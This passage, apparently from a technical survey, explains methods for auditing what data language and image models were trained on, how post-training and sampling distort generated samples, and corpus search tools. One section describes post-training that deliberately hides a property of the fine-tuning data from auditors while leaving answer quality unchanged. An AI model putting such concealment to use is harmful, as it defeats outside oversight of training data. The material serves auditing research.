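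This procedure is poorly suited to the task. If a model had trained on every document in every domain, a perfect method would flag all 5,000 documents from each, and the procedure would estimate equal shares whatever the domains' sizes. An estimate of equal shares would score 35% for LLaMA and 52% for the models trained on the Pile, and many of the baselines score almost the same. Large gains over them are therefore weak evidence that LLMSurgeon works well. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the baselines is not like-for-like.

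Membership inference also works better on some domains than others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares several methods on parts of the Pile. With the largest model tested, a basic method scored 52.8 on GitHub code, 12.9 on Wikipedia and 6.1 on medical papers from PubMed Central. Counting flagged documents could therefore exaggerate the share of code, because training documents that contain code are easier to detect.

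### Small domains and unlisted ones

LLMSurgeon is least reliable when estimating small shares of a corpus, which matter most to an auditor looking for coverage gaps. When the list of domains is long, its estimates of some large shares are also badly wrong.

| Model | Domain | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stack Exchange | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| OLMo-2 | Stack Exchange | 0.3% | 2.9% |
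| LLaMA 7B | ArXiv | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-3 | Books | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Pythia 12B | FreeLaw (court opinions) | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Pythia 12B | NIH ExPorter (research grants) | 0.35% | 7.5% |
| StarCoder | Java | 13.0% | 0% |
| StarCoder | Python | 9.1% | 27.0% |

An auditor who had only the estimates would have concluded that Pythia's corpus contained very little legal text and StarCoder's contained no Java.

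The rule that shares cannot be negative may contribute to these false absences. In the example of web text and code, the correction is based on 10% of web text being mistaken for code. Suppose that 2% of the generated text is code, but that the classifier mistakes only 8% of the generated web text for code because that text is more typical than real web text. About 9.4% of the samples are then classified as code, which is less than the 10% expected if all of them were web text. The best non-negative estimate of code's share is 0%, so a two-point change in one error rate is enough to produce a false absence. Luo and colleagues do not establish whether this happened in their tests.

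Similar domains make the estimate more sensitive to errors. In the same example, the correction divides by 0.7, the difference between the 80% of code and the 10% of web text that the classifier labels as code. For two programming languages with rates of 55% and 45%, it would divide by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of ten points in the estimate. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains, the score for LLaMA 7B fell from 95% to 42%, so they merged the two for the main results.

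The method also assumes that the auditor's list covers the whole corpus. The shares have to add up to 100%, so text from an unlisted source counts towards the listed ones. For instance, the list of six domains has no legal category, so court opinions would probably count as web pages or books. The auditor can't tell from the result whether a whole domain is missing from the list.

The method can also miss a small gap within a broad domain. Suppose web pages make up 80% of a corpus and 0.1% of them are about dentistry. Removing every page about dentistry would lower the web share from 80% to 79.98%, a change far too small for the method to detect. Luo and colleagues therefore describe their task as targeted auditing rather than open-ended discovery.

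The method can be useful when the auditor already knows what to look for. Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training data with prompts from a collection used to study toxic text, and added "toxic" to the list of domains. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, so they rose with the true share but were two to three percentage points too high. Luo and colleagues report no estimate for a model trained without the toxic text, so an estimate of 3% might mean that the training data contained none.

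### What affects the estimate most

Luo and colleagues repeated the main test, changing one part of the method at a time. Leaving out the correction lowered the scores by only one to four points. For LLaMA 7B, the classifier's raw averages scored 93%, and the corrected ones scored 95%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the classifier and the generated text.

The choice of classifier made a larger difference. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 60% on Amber, compared with 79% for the language model that Luo and colleagues normally used. Using 100 reference documents per domain instead of 5,000 lowered the score by 7 to 21 points, depending on the model. Using 10,000 raised Amber's score by four points but slightly lowered the other models' scores.

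The prompts mattered most of all. Luo and colleagues used neutral prompts by default and also tried five other styles:

| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | LLaMA 7B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94% | 95% | 79% |
| Conversational | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| Instructional | 81% | 89% | 70% |
| Expository | 23% | 91% | 92% |
| Mathematics | 79% | 80% | 67% |
| Coding | 23% | 67% | 37% |

Neutral prompts are a reasonable default, but expository ones gave a much better estimate for Amber and a useless one for OLMo-1B. An auditor of a closed corpus cannot calculate these scores, so they cannot pick the best style for a given model. Trying several styles is still useful, because if the estimated shares differ widely between styles, at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

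### Correcting for the model's own distortion

LLMSurgeon corrects the classifier's mistakes but not the difference between what a model read and what it writes. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, propose a way to correct that difference. They start from a data mixing law, a formula that predicts a model's loss on each domain, or how badly it predicts text there, from the training shares α:

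L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij α_j)

The constants c, k and t have to come from training experiments. Liang and colleagues then assume that domain i's share of the generated text, γ_i, equals exp(−L_i). Combining the two formulas gives one equation for each domain:

Σ_j t_ij α_j = log(−(log γ_i + c_i) / k_i)

Solving the equations together gives the training shares.

The assumption about γ_i is doubtful. The loss reflects the probability the model assigns to an individual text, whereas a domain's share is the total probability of all its texts. A domain with a great many different texts can have a large share even if each text is very improbable.

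Liang and colleagues could not test the correction because the constants were not available for large language models. They ran only the first two steps, generating and sorting text, using MAP-Neo 7B, a base model whose training mixture is published. They generated 100,000 texts from an empty prompt at a temperature of 1 and sorted them with a classifier that was more than 90% accurate. The estimated shares were right for Common Crawl and code, which make up much of the corpus, but wrong for the other categories.

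With 100,000 texts, chance can explain very little of this. Liang and colleagues attribute it to messy output and classifier errors. If the classifier mislabels even 5% of the Common Crawl text, the mislabeled texts could outnumber those that actually belong in a small category.

### Properties of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets usually cover one kind of material, so an auditor can write prompts that resemble it and measure a more specific property of the data than where it came from. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called PropInfer, which uses ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. For the main test, the researchers made datasets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, and fine-tuned three base models on them.

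To estimate the share, the researchers gave each fine-tuned model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question.", and generated 2,000 texts from each. GPT-4o labelled the patient's gender, and the researchers left out unclear cases and averaged the results. They fine-tuned models to predict either the whole conversation or only the doctor's replies. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

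| Model and training | 30% female | 50% female | 70% female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, whole conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, whole conversation | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3, whole conversation | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 1, replies only | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, replies only | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3, replies only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

The errors are small when the model was trained on whole conversations, but they can be large when it was trained only on the replies. Training on replies does little to change how the model writes the patient's part, where gender usually appears. Before fine-tuning, the models wrote about female patients 63% to 68% of the time. When Llama 1 was trained on replies from data with 30% female patients, the estimate was off by 36.5 points, which puts it at about 67%, close to the base model's 64%. An auditor who did not know how the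 developer had fine-tuned the model could have reported the base model's tendencies as a property of the new data.

Running the same prompts on the base model is a simple check. If the share in its outputs is about the same, the samples may provide no information about the fine-tuning data. Asking the fine-tuned model directly for the percentage did not work as a substitute for sampling. For Llama 3 trained on whole conversations, the average error was 13 points, about the same as always answering 50%.

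Huang and colleagues also tested a method for auditors who have similar data and know how the developer fine-tuned the model. They trained 35 to 42 further models on data with known shares of female patients, from 20% to 80%. They measured how often each model used particular words and fitted a formula that predicts the share from those frequencies. For models trained only on replies, the method reduced the average errors to between 7 and 22 points. When they used Llama 3 for the further models and Llama 1 as the target, the errors for shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to 20.

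Childbirth's share of a dataset was harder to estimate than that of two other medical topics. In a dataset of 50,000 conversations, 5.1% concerned mental disorders, 12.7% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth. Estimates from Llama 3 trained on whole conversations were off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders, 1.8 for digestive disorders and 4.6 for childbirth. The base model had written about childbirth in only 0.3% of its texts, so the fine-tuned model probably still wrote about it too rarely. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the subject. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that developers can also use post-training deliberately to make such estimates less accurate.

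### Evidence in the tokenizer

A model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can provide some evidence about the training corpus without any generated samples. Developers build it from a collection of text, ideally one similar to that corpus. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. The ordered list of merges therefore records which pair was most common at each step. In the tokenizer for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a sign that the data contained a lot of code.

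Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turn this record into estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pair "th" occurs 50 times in a sample of English and 10 times in an equal amount of Python, while "()" occurs 5 times in the English and 40 times in the Python. If the tokenizer merged "th" first and English made up a share α of its data, then

50α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 40(1 − α)

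so α is at least 40%. Each later merge adds similar limits. Because the auditor's samples differ from the original data, some limits will conflict, and the software finds the shares that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language for mixtures of ten languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of English text. When they used Wikipedia pages as the samples for a tokenizer trained on general web pages, the error for ten languages rose to 1.7 points. The estimates also got worse when the researchers left some languages off the list, but were still much better than random guesses.

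These errors are far smaller than those from generated text, and the method works on closed models whose tokenizers are public. It put the share of non-English text at 39% for GPT-4o and 3% for GPT-3.5. However, the tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23%. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a mixture with more books.

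Developers could also withhold a tokenizer's merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can work without this list, and the vocabulary alone reveals less about the training data.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common a phrase is from its token's position in the vocabulary. Earlier tokens tend to be more frequent, and the researchers measured this relationship on public datasets. They classed 773 (47%) of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary as pornography, gambling or other unwanted content. From the position of one adult performer's name, they estimated that related pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data, although no published figure is available to check this estimate.

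GPT-4o correctly explained only 44% of these tokens, compared with 88% of ordinary Chinese tokens, and sometimes could not even repeat them. Such a failure suggests that a phrase was common in the tokenizer's data but rare in at least part of the model's training data, perhaps because the developer filtered it out after building the tokenizer. Testing for such failures is one of the few ways to detect missing content without first guessing what it is, but it can only find phrases common enough to have their own token.

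### Evidence in the weights

When the weights are public, an auditor can also look at each token's embedding, the list of numbers the model stores for it. The embedding's norm, which is its length as a vector, can show whether the token ever occurred in training. In GPT-OSS, which has about 200,000 tokens, about 936 have very low norms. These tokens probably never occurred in training, since they include reserved markers and byte values that valid text never contains. Some tokens with high norms come from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Other aspects of training also affect the norms, so the norms are better for choosing tokens to investigate than for estimating how common a phrase was.

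In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) look for effects of word frequency on a model's internal representations. For a relation such as a band's lead singer, a single linear formula can sometimes convert the model's representation of "John Lennon" into that of "The Beatles", and do the same for other singers and bands. They found that such a formula works better when the paired names appear together more often in the corpus.

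They used this to predict how often a name occurs in a corpus. They fitted the predictor on OLMo, whose corpus is public, and applied it to another open model, GPT-J. Its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always predicting the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Predictions of how often two names appear together, which would be more useful for finding spurious co-occurrences, were barely more accurate than the average.

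A model can learn a fact and still show only a weak internal trace of it. The linear formula worked poorly for the relation between stars and their constellations. But OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the corpus.

Individual predictions can also be very wrong. The name "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. Merullo and colleagues predicted 5,826 occurrences when they measured the relation between Prince William and his mother, but 131 when they used Prince Harry.

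## How post-training and sampling settings change the samples

Most of the models in the previous section were base models or models fine-tuned on a single dataset. Commercial products have usually gone through several stages of post-training, which can greatly change what they write. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, for example, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple requests such as "Write a story." The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories, and 26% had a character called Elias.

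The training data for OLMo 3, one of the four models, is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could check whether it mentioned lighthouses often, as an auditor might have guessed. The table gives occurrences per million words, combining the generated stories from all four models.

| Word | Generated stories | Fiction in OLMo 3's corpus | Fiction in its post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
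| Elias | 2,428 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

"Lighthouse" was about 650 times as common in the generated stories as in the corpus's fiction. Even in the post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 most typical words. Many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid both, but they did not test this.

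### Preference training

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training reduces variety because the people comparing answers tend to favour familiar text.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. The usual goal of preference training is to give each answer y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before the training, r(y) is its reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for typical answers, α log π₀(y), on top of a reward for quality, q(y). Then

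π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

If α equals β, the training squares the original probabilities. Two equally good answers that had probabilities of 90% and 10% end up at about 99% and 1%. A low temperature has the same effect on a single choice, but an auditor cannot switch off the effect of the training.

*From Simulation to Enaction* compared a post-trained model with its base model on eight open prompts, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Each model generated 50 completions per prompt at a temperature of 1. For every prompt, the post-trained model's completions covered fewer topics, and the most common topic made up a larger share of them. Fifty completions are enough to show this concentration but not to establish that a topic is missing.

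The same study found that the narrowing depends on context. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 on its own replies, equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 equally likely tokens, and 1.74 on ordinary web text without a chat template, equivalent to choosing among about 5.7. Differences in content probably explain part of this gap. But the model's entropy was also lower on its own replies than on other models' replies to the same prompts, and the base model showed almost no such difference.

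Post-training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. In Stable Diffusion, preference training brought the generated pictures closer to the real ones.

### Training on other models' outputs and on checkable problems

Many developers train a model to imitate answers written by other models, then often use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect of each stage on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt from 15 sets of tasks and measured how much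 the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that it lost so much variety because it copied those models' narrow range of answers. The Instruct version started from the first Think checkpoint and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources, but preference training then removed much of what it had regained.

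The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost little variety on average. Those rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. But on a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, probably because it favoured the single most reliable method.

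Part of the loss of diversity comes from removing wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a set of instructions with checkable requirements. Users might welcome fewer wrong answers, but their removal further distorts an auditor's view of the corpus, which contains common mistakes too.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers to the same prompt varied, so their results do not show how much training on mathematics leads a model to write about mathematics unprompted, as the GPT-OSS models often did.

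### Temperature and top-p

Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers and rescales them, so the common word's share becomes

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%

and the rare word's share falls to about 1%. With a top-p of 0.9, the rare word disappears completely, because the common one reaches 90% by itself. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The temperature would reduce the rare word to 2.5%, and top-p would then remove it. They used these settings for the base model too, although its developers recommend a temperature of 1, so their figures may understate its normal variety.

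Small changes compound over a whole text. If an unusual kind of document requires three such rare choices in a row, the model starts one about once in 1,000 attempts at a temperature of 1 and once in 550,000 at 0.5. The real effect may be larger. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that, at low temperatures, even a base model's entropy fell as the text went on, because a run of predictable words made the next word more predictable.

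An auditor who knows the temperature can sometimes undo its effect. For a question with a one-word answer, raising each answer's share of the samples to the power T and rescaling recovers the original probabilities. At T = 0.5, for example, shares of 98.8% and 1.2% become 90% and 10%. This does not work for how often whole texts cover each subject, or for anything that top-p has removed.

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared generated text directly with the training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training corpora of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, along with the two to four tokens that followed, and had each model continue the same openings. To measure variety, they subtracted the entropy of the openings alone from the entropy of the openings and continuations together. They converted the result into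 an effective number of distinguishable continuations, shown here for 20,000 samples.

| Continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Always the most likely token | 219 | 176 | 179 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Sampling from the full probabilities | 297 | 242 | 239 |

When these models always chose the most likely token, their continuations had only 65–69% of the variety of the training text. Even unrestricted sampling from the full probabilities raised this only to 88–92%, and setting top-p to 0.9 lowered that by about three percentage points.

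The gap generally widened as Wu and Farnia increased the number of samples, and it narrowed when the model had a longer opening to continue. For 64-token continuations, full sampling kept 89–94% of the variety after 8-token openings and 95–96% after 32-token openings. The gap might therefore be even larger for unprompted text, though they did not test this. The measure does not identify which continuations are missing.

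### Guidance in image generators

In an idealised calculation, guidance of strength w gives each picture x a probability proportional to

p(x | caption) × [p(x | caption) / p(x)]^(w − 1)

where p(x) is the picture's probability without a caption. The part in square brackets measures how much the caption raises that probability.

Suppose that 90% of the pictures for "dumbbell" include an arm at w = 1, and that the caption raises the probability of pictures with an arm by twice the factor it does for pictures without one. At w = 3, the odds of an arm rise from 9:1 to 36:1, so 2.7% of the pictures lack one. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, about 0.1% do.

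Guidance favours the pictures that fit the caption most distinctly, which aren't always the most common ones. If a dumbbell alone on a plain background fits the caption better, strong guidance would make such pictures more common among the samples, and an auditor would underestimate how often arms and dumbbells appear together in the data. Real generators follow the formula only roughly, so an auditor who can change w should count the pictures with arms both at w = 1 and at the usual setting. Pictures made at w = 1 are often less clear and so harder to label.

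Wu and Farnia also found that pictures from four generators were less varied than ImageNet photographs of the same classes. With captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, SDXL's pictures had an effective number of 30, compared with 41 for the photographs. This comparison is less direct because MS-COCO is not SDXL's own training corpus. Wu and Farnia did not vary the strength of guidance, so these results do not show how much of the loss of variety is due to guidance.

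### When different products give similar answers

Similar post-training can make products from different companies resemble each other, as the lighthouse stories suggest, so a subject that several models never mention may still be in their training data. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages word for word. In its best-known example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

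Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute part of this. When they relabelled answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% weaving, with the rest spread over many rarer comparisons. They also criticise the similarity measure. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still exceeded the original study's threshold 20–32% of the time because they answered the same request. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

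Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reflecting what people write. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes this comparison for 23 models and 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from people. An auditor therefore gets more variety by switching models than by repeating a prompt with the same model, but still less than people's answers would provide.

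### Prompts that bring back variety

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses*, the answers to "Name a US state" then closely matched the training data.

Asking for probabilities may not be what helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), plain requests for many answers, without probabilities, worked about as well or better. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 89.8% for coverage, compared with 68.6% for the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

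Rewording a request has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models, including an instruction to avoid whatever most language models would write. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

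A model can also describe a set of probabilities correctly and still fail to follow them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. Across their tests, the best change to the prompt or sampling method removed only 19% of the error. An auditor can use prompts like these to find out whether a model has learned about rare content, but should not assume that content appears as often in the corpus as it does in the answers.

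### Post-training that hides a property

In their 2026 paper on deliberately hiding a property, Huang and colleagues reused the ChatDoctor conversations and the same three shares of female patients. They took versions of Llama 1 fine-tuned on whole conversations and used either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train them further to write about female patients half the time. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of two ways of estimating the true share.

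| Further training | Counting patients in samples | Using word frequencies | Quality of medical answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Always guessing 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | – |

After the further training, counting patients was no better than guessing, but the word-frequency method still gave some information. Answer quality hardly changed, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

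Huang and colleagues had used the same prompts for the further training and for the estimates. With new prompts, the counting error was 11.7 points after DPO and 7.6 after GRPO, compared with 4.2 without further training. Changing the prompts recovered some of the lost information, especially after GRPO. Ordinary post-training has other aims and may distort a given property much less.

### Sampling a base model, or something close to one

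If the developer has released the base model, an auditor should sample from it at a temperature of 1 with top-p off. Raising the temperature of the post-trained model is a poor substitute. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which higher temperatures increased the novelty of text only slightly and its incoherence more clearly.

Comparing checkpoints can show which stage of training introduced a distortion. If law makes up 2% of a base model's samples but 0.2% of the final model's, post-training is the likely cause. A subject that is rare at every checkpoint is more likely to reflect a gap in the training data, though the base model may also underproduce a subject that its data covers.

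OpenAI did not release a base model for GPT-OSS, so the researcher Jack Morris tried to make something close to one. According to VentureBeat (2025), he trained gpt-oss-20b further on about 20,000 web documents from the public FineWeb dataset. The training adjusted only three layers, using about 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total. Morris reasoned that the original knowledge was still in the weights and that a small change would be enough to make the model write ordinary text again.

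The resulting model, gpt-oss-20b-base, no longer reasons step by step by default, and it writes more varied text. Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but not its original weights. Different weights can produce similar probabilities. Some effects of post-training also remain. For example, the model sometimes still answers like a polite assistant when the prompt is laid out as a conversation. Outsiders can't measure the error without OpenAI's own base model for comparison.

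The FineWeb documents also complicate an audit, because the mix of subjects in gpt-oss-20b-base's texts could partly reflect them. Morris kept the update small so that the model would learn nothing new, but the most recent training data can dominate unprompted text, as Danish did with DFM Decoder. Memorised passages are safer evidence of the original training data, provided they do not appear in the 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. Applying the same method to the finished OLMo 3 and comparing the result with its published base model would show how large the error can be.

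## Searching the data directly and confirming a suspected gap

Hamilton and Mimno could tell that the lighthouses did not come from OLMo 3's corpus because they could count the word there. An auditor with access to the corpus can often answer questions in seconds that thousands of model samples would leave open. But searches also miss things, and some faults are easier to see in the model than in the data.

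### Counting and searching text

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced WIMBD, a set of tools that count things such as duplicate documents, web domains and common phrases across a whole corpus. The paper reports results for ten corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

Counting something new this way usually means going through the corpus again, which an index avoids. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the software can count them by finding just the first and last. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only about one step to the search.

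A suffix array is several times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index that is only 44% the size of the text but is slower to search.

| Tool | Corpus | Preparation | Time for one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMBD | C4 (839 GB) | 47 hours and about $443 for 22 analyses | – |
| Infini-gram | RedPajama (1.4 trillion tokens) | 2 days on one machine, 10 TB of disk | under 0.02 seconds |
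| Infini-gram mini | Five datasets (46 TB) | 50 days on one machine, 20 TB of disk | 0.4 seconds for a short word, up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters |

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He et al., 2025) built a similar index for Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models. Counting 100 names took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours with an ordinary text search.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages of a model's reply that occur word for word in its 4.6 trillion training tokens, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the passage. The tool can't find coverage gaps, because it only looks up text that the model has produced.

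### What a text search misses

Some statistics reduce the need to think of a search term first. Elazar and colleagues compared how common words rank in different corpora, and found that car makers such as Toyota rank about 900th in LAION's English captions but below 6,000th in C4. An auditor could use the same comparison to list words that are unexpectedly rare in a corpus, then investigate them as possible gaps. Document lengths can also reveal oddities. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, for example, are mathematics exercises cut to exactly 8,194 characters.

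Exact searches also miss text that differs slightly from the search term, so a count of zero for one wording is weak evidence of a gap. Elazar and colleagues found no identical documents in S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, and peS2o, a cleaned version of it, because the formatting differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace had trouble finding the source of longer code snippets with renamed variables. To avoid undercounting people and places, He and colleagues searched for every known alias of each one and added up the results.

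C4's developers filtered it using a list of offensive words, so it can be used to test how a search performs on a known omission. Elazar and colleagues searched for offensive terms that do not refer to minorities. They found only 47 uses in C4's 154 billion tokens, compared with 3.55 million in the 7.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText, which had no such filter. The search clearly detected the missing words, but an automatic classifier still labelled 5.75% of C4's documents as toxic. Some of these may be false positives, but an auditor who inferred from the word count that C4 contained no toxic text would probably have been wrong.

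### Searching image collections by caption

The LAION collections are too large to look through by hand, so auditors often search the captions. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the English captions exactly duplicate another caption, and that "Front Cover" occurs a million times. About 6% of the images come from the shopping platform Shopify.

The captions average about 13 words and punctuation marks, so they leave out most of what is in a picture. A search for captions containing both "dumbbell" and "arm" would miss most of the photographs that show both, because few people would mention the arm. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so the matches can be unrepresentative as well as incomplete. A caption search is useful for collecting candidate images, but a person or a classifier then has to examine them. Girrbach and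 colleagues used automatic classifiers to label the people in LAION-400M.

### Ranking training images by a feature

Another approach is to have a classifier sort the photographs. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used the final-layer features of a robust ResNet-50. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each class, calculate how much each feature contributes to the class score on average, which is its average activation multiplied by its weight.
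2. Keep the five features that contribute most.
3. For each of these, find the five photographs that excite it most and mark the areas it responds to.
4. Ask five people whether the feature shows the object, a separate object or the background.

People judged 160 of the 1,160 features in 232 ImageNet classes to be spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes. It found that 630 of the 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature were spurious, affecting 357 classes. The true number is probably higher, since the study examined only five features per class.

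Wang and colleagues then scored every photograph x in a class by

s(x) = average of (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

where r_i(x) is how strongly the photograph activates spurious feature i, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. The average covers all the spurious features of the class. Sorting the otter photographs by this score puts otters in water at the top and otters on land at the bottom.

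The photographs that score lowest on a feature are the place to look for a coverage gap. If one of the features for "dumbbell" responded to arms, an auditor could sort the photographs by that feature and look at the 20 with the lowest scores. If even these showed arms, probably very few of the other 1,280 or so would show a dumbbell without an arm.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on models by comparing the accuracy of 89 models on the top and bottom photographs of each class. All the models were less accurate overall on photographs with weak spurious cues. The classes with the largest differences in accuracy tended to be the same across models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the data matters far more than the training method. Neuhaus and colleagues found large differences between networks, but the two results are compatible because networks can rely on spurious features to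 different degrees and still have the most trouble with the same classes.

In a few classes, models did worse when the cue was present, because it was more strongly associated with another class. Many of these photographs had the wrong label or showed several objects, so the ranking can also help find labelling errors.

Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues with no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race, but it does not always miss them. In a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, Wang and colleagues found features whose strongest activations all came from photographs that appeared to show people of the same race.

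### When a count does not predict the effect

Even an accurate count does not show what a model learned from the data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and calculated the directions in which the weights changed most. To find out what each direction represented, they ran a million conversations through the fine-tuned model. Another language model then described what the conversations with the most extreme values along that direction had in common.

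They applied this to OLMo 7B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and compared the number of directions for each subject with how common that subject is in the data.

| Subject | Share of fine-tuning data | Matching directions, out of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
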